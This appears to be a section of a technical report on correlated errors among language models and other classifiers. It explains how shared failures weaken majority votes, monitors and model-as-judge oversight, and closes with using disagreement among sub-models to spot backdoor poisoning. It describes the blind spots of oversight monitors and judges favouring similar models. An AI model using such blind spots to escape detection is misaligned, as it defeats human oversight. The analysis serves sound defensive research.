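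### When some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written independently need not fail independently. Let θ(x) be the *difficulty* of input x, meaning the share of all the programs a team might write that would fail on it. For one particular input, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

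P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the answer for independent failures. The second is never negative, and it is 0 only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs on average, and most of the failures come from a difficult 1% of inputs on which it fails 90% of the time. These contribute 0.9 percentage points of the failure rate, so the model must fail on about 0.1% of the other inputs. Two such models both fail with probability

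0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.00101² = 0.0081,

or 0.81%. With independent failures it would be 0.01%, which is 81 times lower. Once one model has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input is 81%, because the first failure suggests that the input is difficult.

In this example, a majority vote among three models is wrong on 0.97% of inputs, barely better than the 1% for a single model. Flagging any disagreement works better, at least with a large group. With ten models, at least one is right on 65% of the difficult inputs. But this method would also flag about 1% of the ordinary inputs, where one model is wrong and the rest are right.

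Eckhardt and Lee considered a less extreme case, in which versions failed 0.02% of the time on average. It took 17 versions to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently. They also showed that adding versions can make a vote worse, because when most programs fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to have a majority that fails.

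*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) evaluates a group of models by the probability that they all fail together instead of by each model's own error rate. If every bank's model makes mistakes about the same people, someone wrongly refused a loan gains little by applying to another bank.

### How often language models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. A monitor comparing the answers of two typical HELM models would therefore miss the error on about three of every five questions that both got wrong. Some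 of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would count two correct answers as a shared error.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. On HELM, this agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. Better models make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers catches a smaller share of the cases where both are wrong.

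Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also takes the models' probabilities into account:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose each model gives the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Expected agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

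Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty was not the main reason for the trend.

Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges of one another's answers. Nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this arose because accurate models both resembled the judges and deserved high scores, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model.

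### Measurements from 2026

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 recent models and compressed the answers in pairs. Two texts with many patterns in common take less space when compressed together. If C is compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

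(C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)].

Two texts that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,800 bytes together are 0.67 apart. Tieman and Markou then adjusted this distance to remove the effect of differences in how often each character occurs.

On ten other sets of questions, the researchers measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, adjusted so that 0 means no more often than expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most. When the pairs were sorted by differences in meaning instead, the averages were nearly equal (0.141 and 0.139). A developer could use the compression test to choose models for a monitor, but it is a weak guide. Its rank correlation with shared failure was only −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, and even the most different pairs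 shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model (90.5%). Disagreement could still have flagged most of the vote's errors, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those that the vote got wrong. But someone reading all 15 answers would have to work out which dissenter to believe, and would have to ignore the dissents on questions that the vote got right.

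Forecasting produces even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. These correlations probably overstate how many mistakes the models share. If two models give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical however it lands, although neither has made a mistake.

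### Seeds, architectures and data

Running the same model several times adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that used the same language model. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten agents and ρ = 0.68, that is 1.4. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten honest agents was 67.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

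Using different architectures makes models somewhat less likely to share mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs did. That difference is small compared with the average agreement of 42%, so most of the agreement has other causes. Goel and colleagues studied models based on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that switching to it may not make errors more varied.

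Training models on different data appears to reduce shared mistakes more than other changes to their training do. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image classifiers whose training differed by as little as the random initialisation or as much as the dataset. For each pair, it measured the share of images that only one classifier got right. For two classifiers that are each 75% accurate, this share is 37.5% if their errors are independent and 0 if they fail on the same images. The share grew as the training methods diverged and was highest for pairs trained on different datasets.

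This is encouraging for slicing, but different datasets are not the same as random slices of one dataset. Networks that differ only in their seeds share every quirk of their common training set, which fits the earlier finding that a single larger network can match them. Random slices keep models from sharing accidental quirks, such as a few mislabelled photographs that fall in one slice, but the models still share patterns that run through the whole collection, such as the grass behind every cow.

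A shared base model limits the variety further. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently built from a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. Sub-models fine-tuned on different slices can inherit the base model's ordinary mistakes as well as its backdoors.

Developers can't always tell when models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

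### How different the slices have to be

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty formula to versions built by deliberately different methods. If an input's difficulty is θ_A under method A and θ_B under method B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

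With random slicing, the same process produces every sub-model, so the covariance equals the variance of difficulty and can't be negative, as it can be with skewed slicing. In the next table, each sub-model still fails on 1% of inputs, and most of these failures are among the 1% of inputs that are difficult for it. The two sub-models share only some of their difficult inputs.

| Difficult inputs shared by both | Both fail | Compared with independent failures |
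|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81% | 81 times as often |
| Half | 0.41% | 41 times as often |
| One in ten | 0.083% | 8 times as often |
| One in a hundred | 0.010% | Equally often |
| None | 0.0019% | One fifth as often |

Moderate skew therefore helps only moderately. For the sub-models to fail together as rarely as independent models would, they can share only one in a hundred of their difficult inputs. Slicing the data by source could achieve that for mistakes that come from particular sources, such as an error on one medical website. It can't help with questions that no source covers, or with a false belief that every source repeats.

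The table also assumes that skew doesn't reduce accuracy, but a sub-model trained on narrower data usually makes more mistakes. Suppose skewed slicing makes failures fully independent but raises each sub-model's failure rate from 1% to 3%. Both now fail on 0.09% of inputs instead of 0.81%, so even if their wrong answers always match, the monitor misses one ninth as many errors. But exactly one of them fails on 5.8% of inputs instead of 0.38%, so there are about 15 times as many disagreements to investigate. At a failure rate of 9%, skewing the slices gains nothing, because joint failures are back at 0.81% and the sub-models disagree on 16% of inputs.

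How much accuracy a model loses when trained on a slice depends on the data. Splitting the ImageNet data into three random slices lowered the classifier's accuracy by 17 percentage points simply because each slice was smaller, whereas a classifier of news headlines did as well with one month of data as with twelve. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method can be so unreliable that pairing it with a good one is worse than using the good one twice. But an alarm that any version can raise fails only when every version fails, and for such systems they report that it is best to spread the versions evenly over the methods, if the methods are otherwise equally good. With five sub-models and three ways of choosing training data, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This result doesn't apply to majority votes, where they note that mixing methods can do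 worse than using a single one.

Shared mistakes do much less harm to a monitor that looks for poison in a single slice. Suppose ten sub-models all mistake a lynx for a cat, and a trigger makes the poisoned one call it a truck. It still stands out, because the other nine agree on the wrong answer. Shared mistakes also reduce the ordinary disagreement that causes false alarms. Sub-models used to detect poison should therefore be as alike as possible except in whether they trained on it. Detecting accidental mistakes instead requires sub-models that have difficulty with different inputs.
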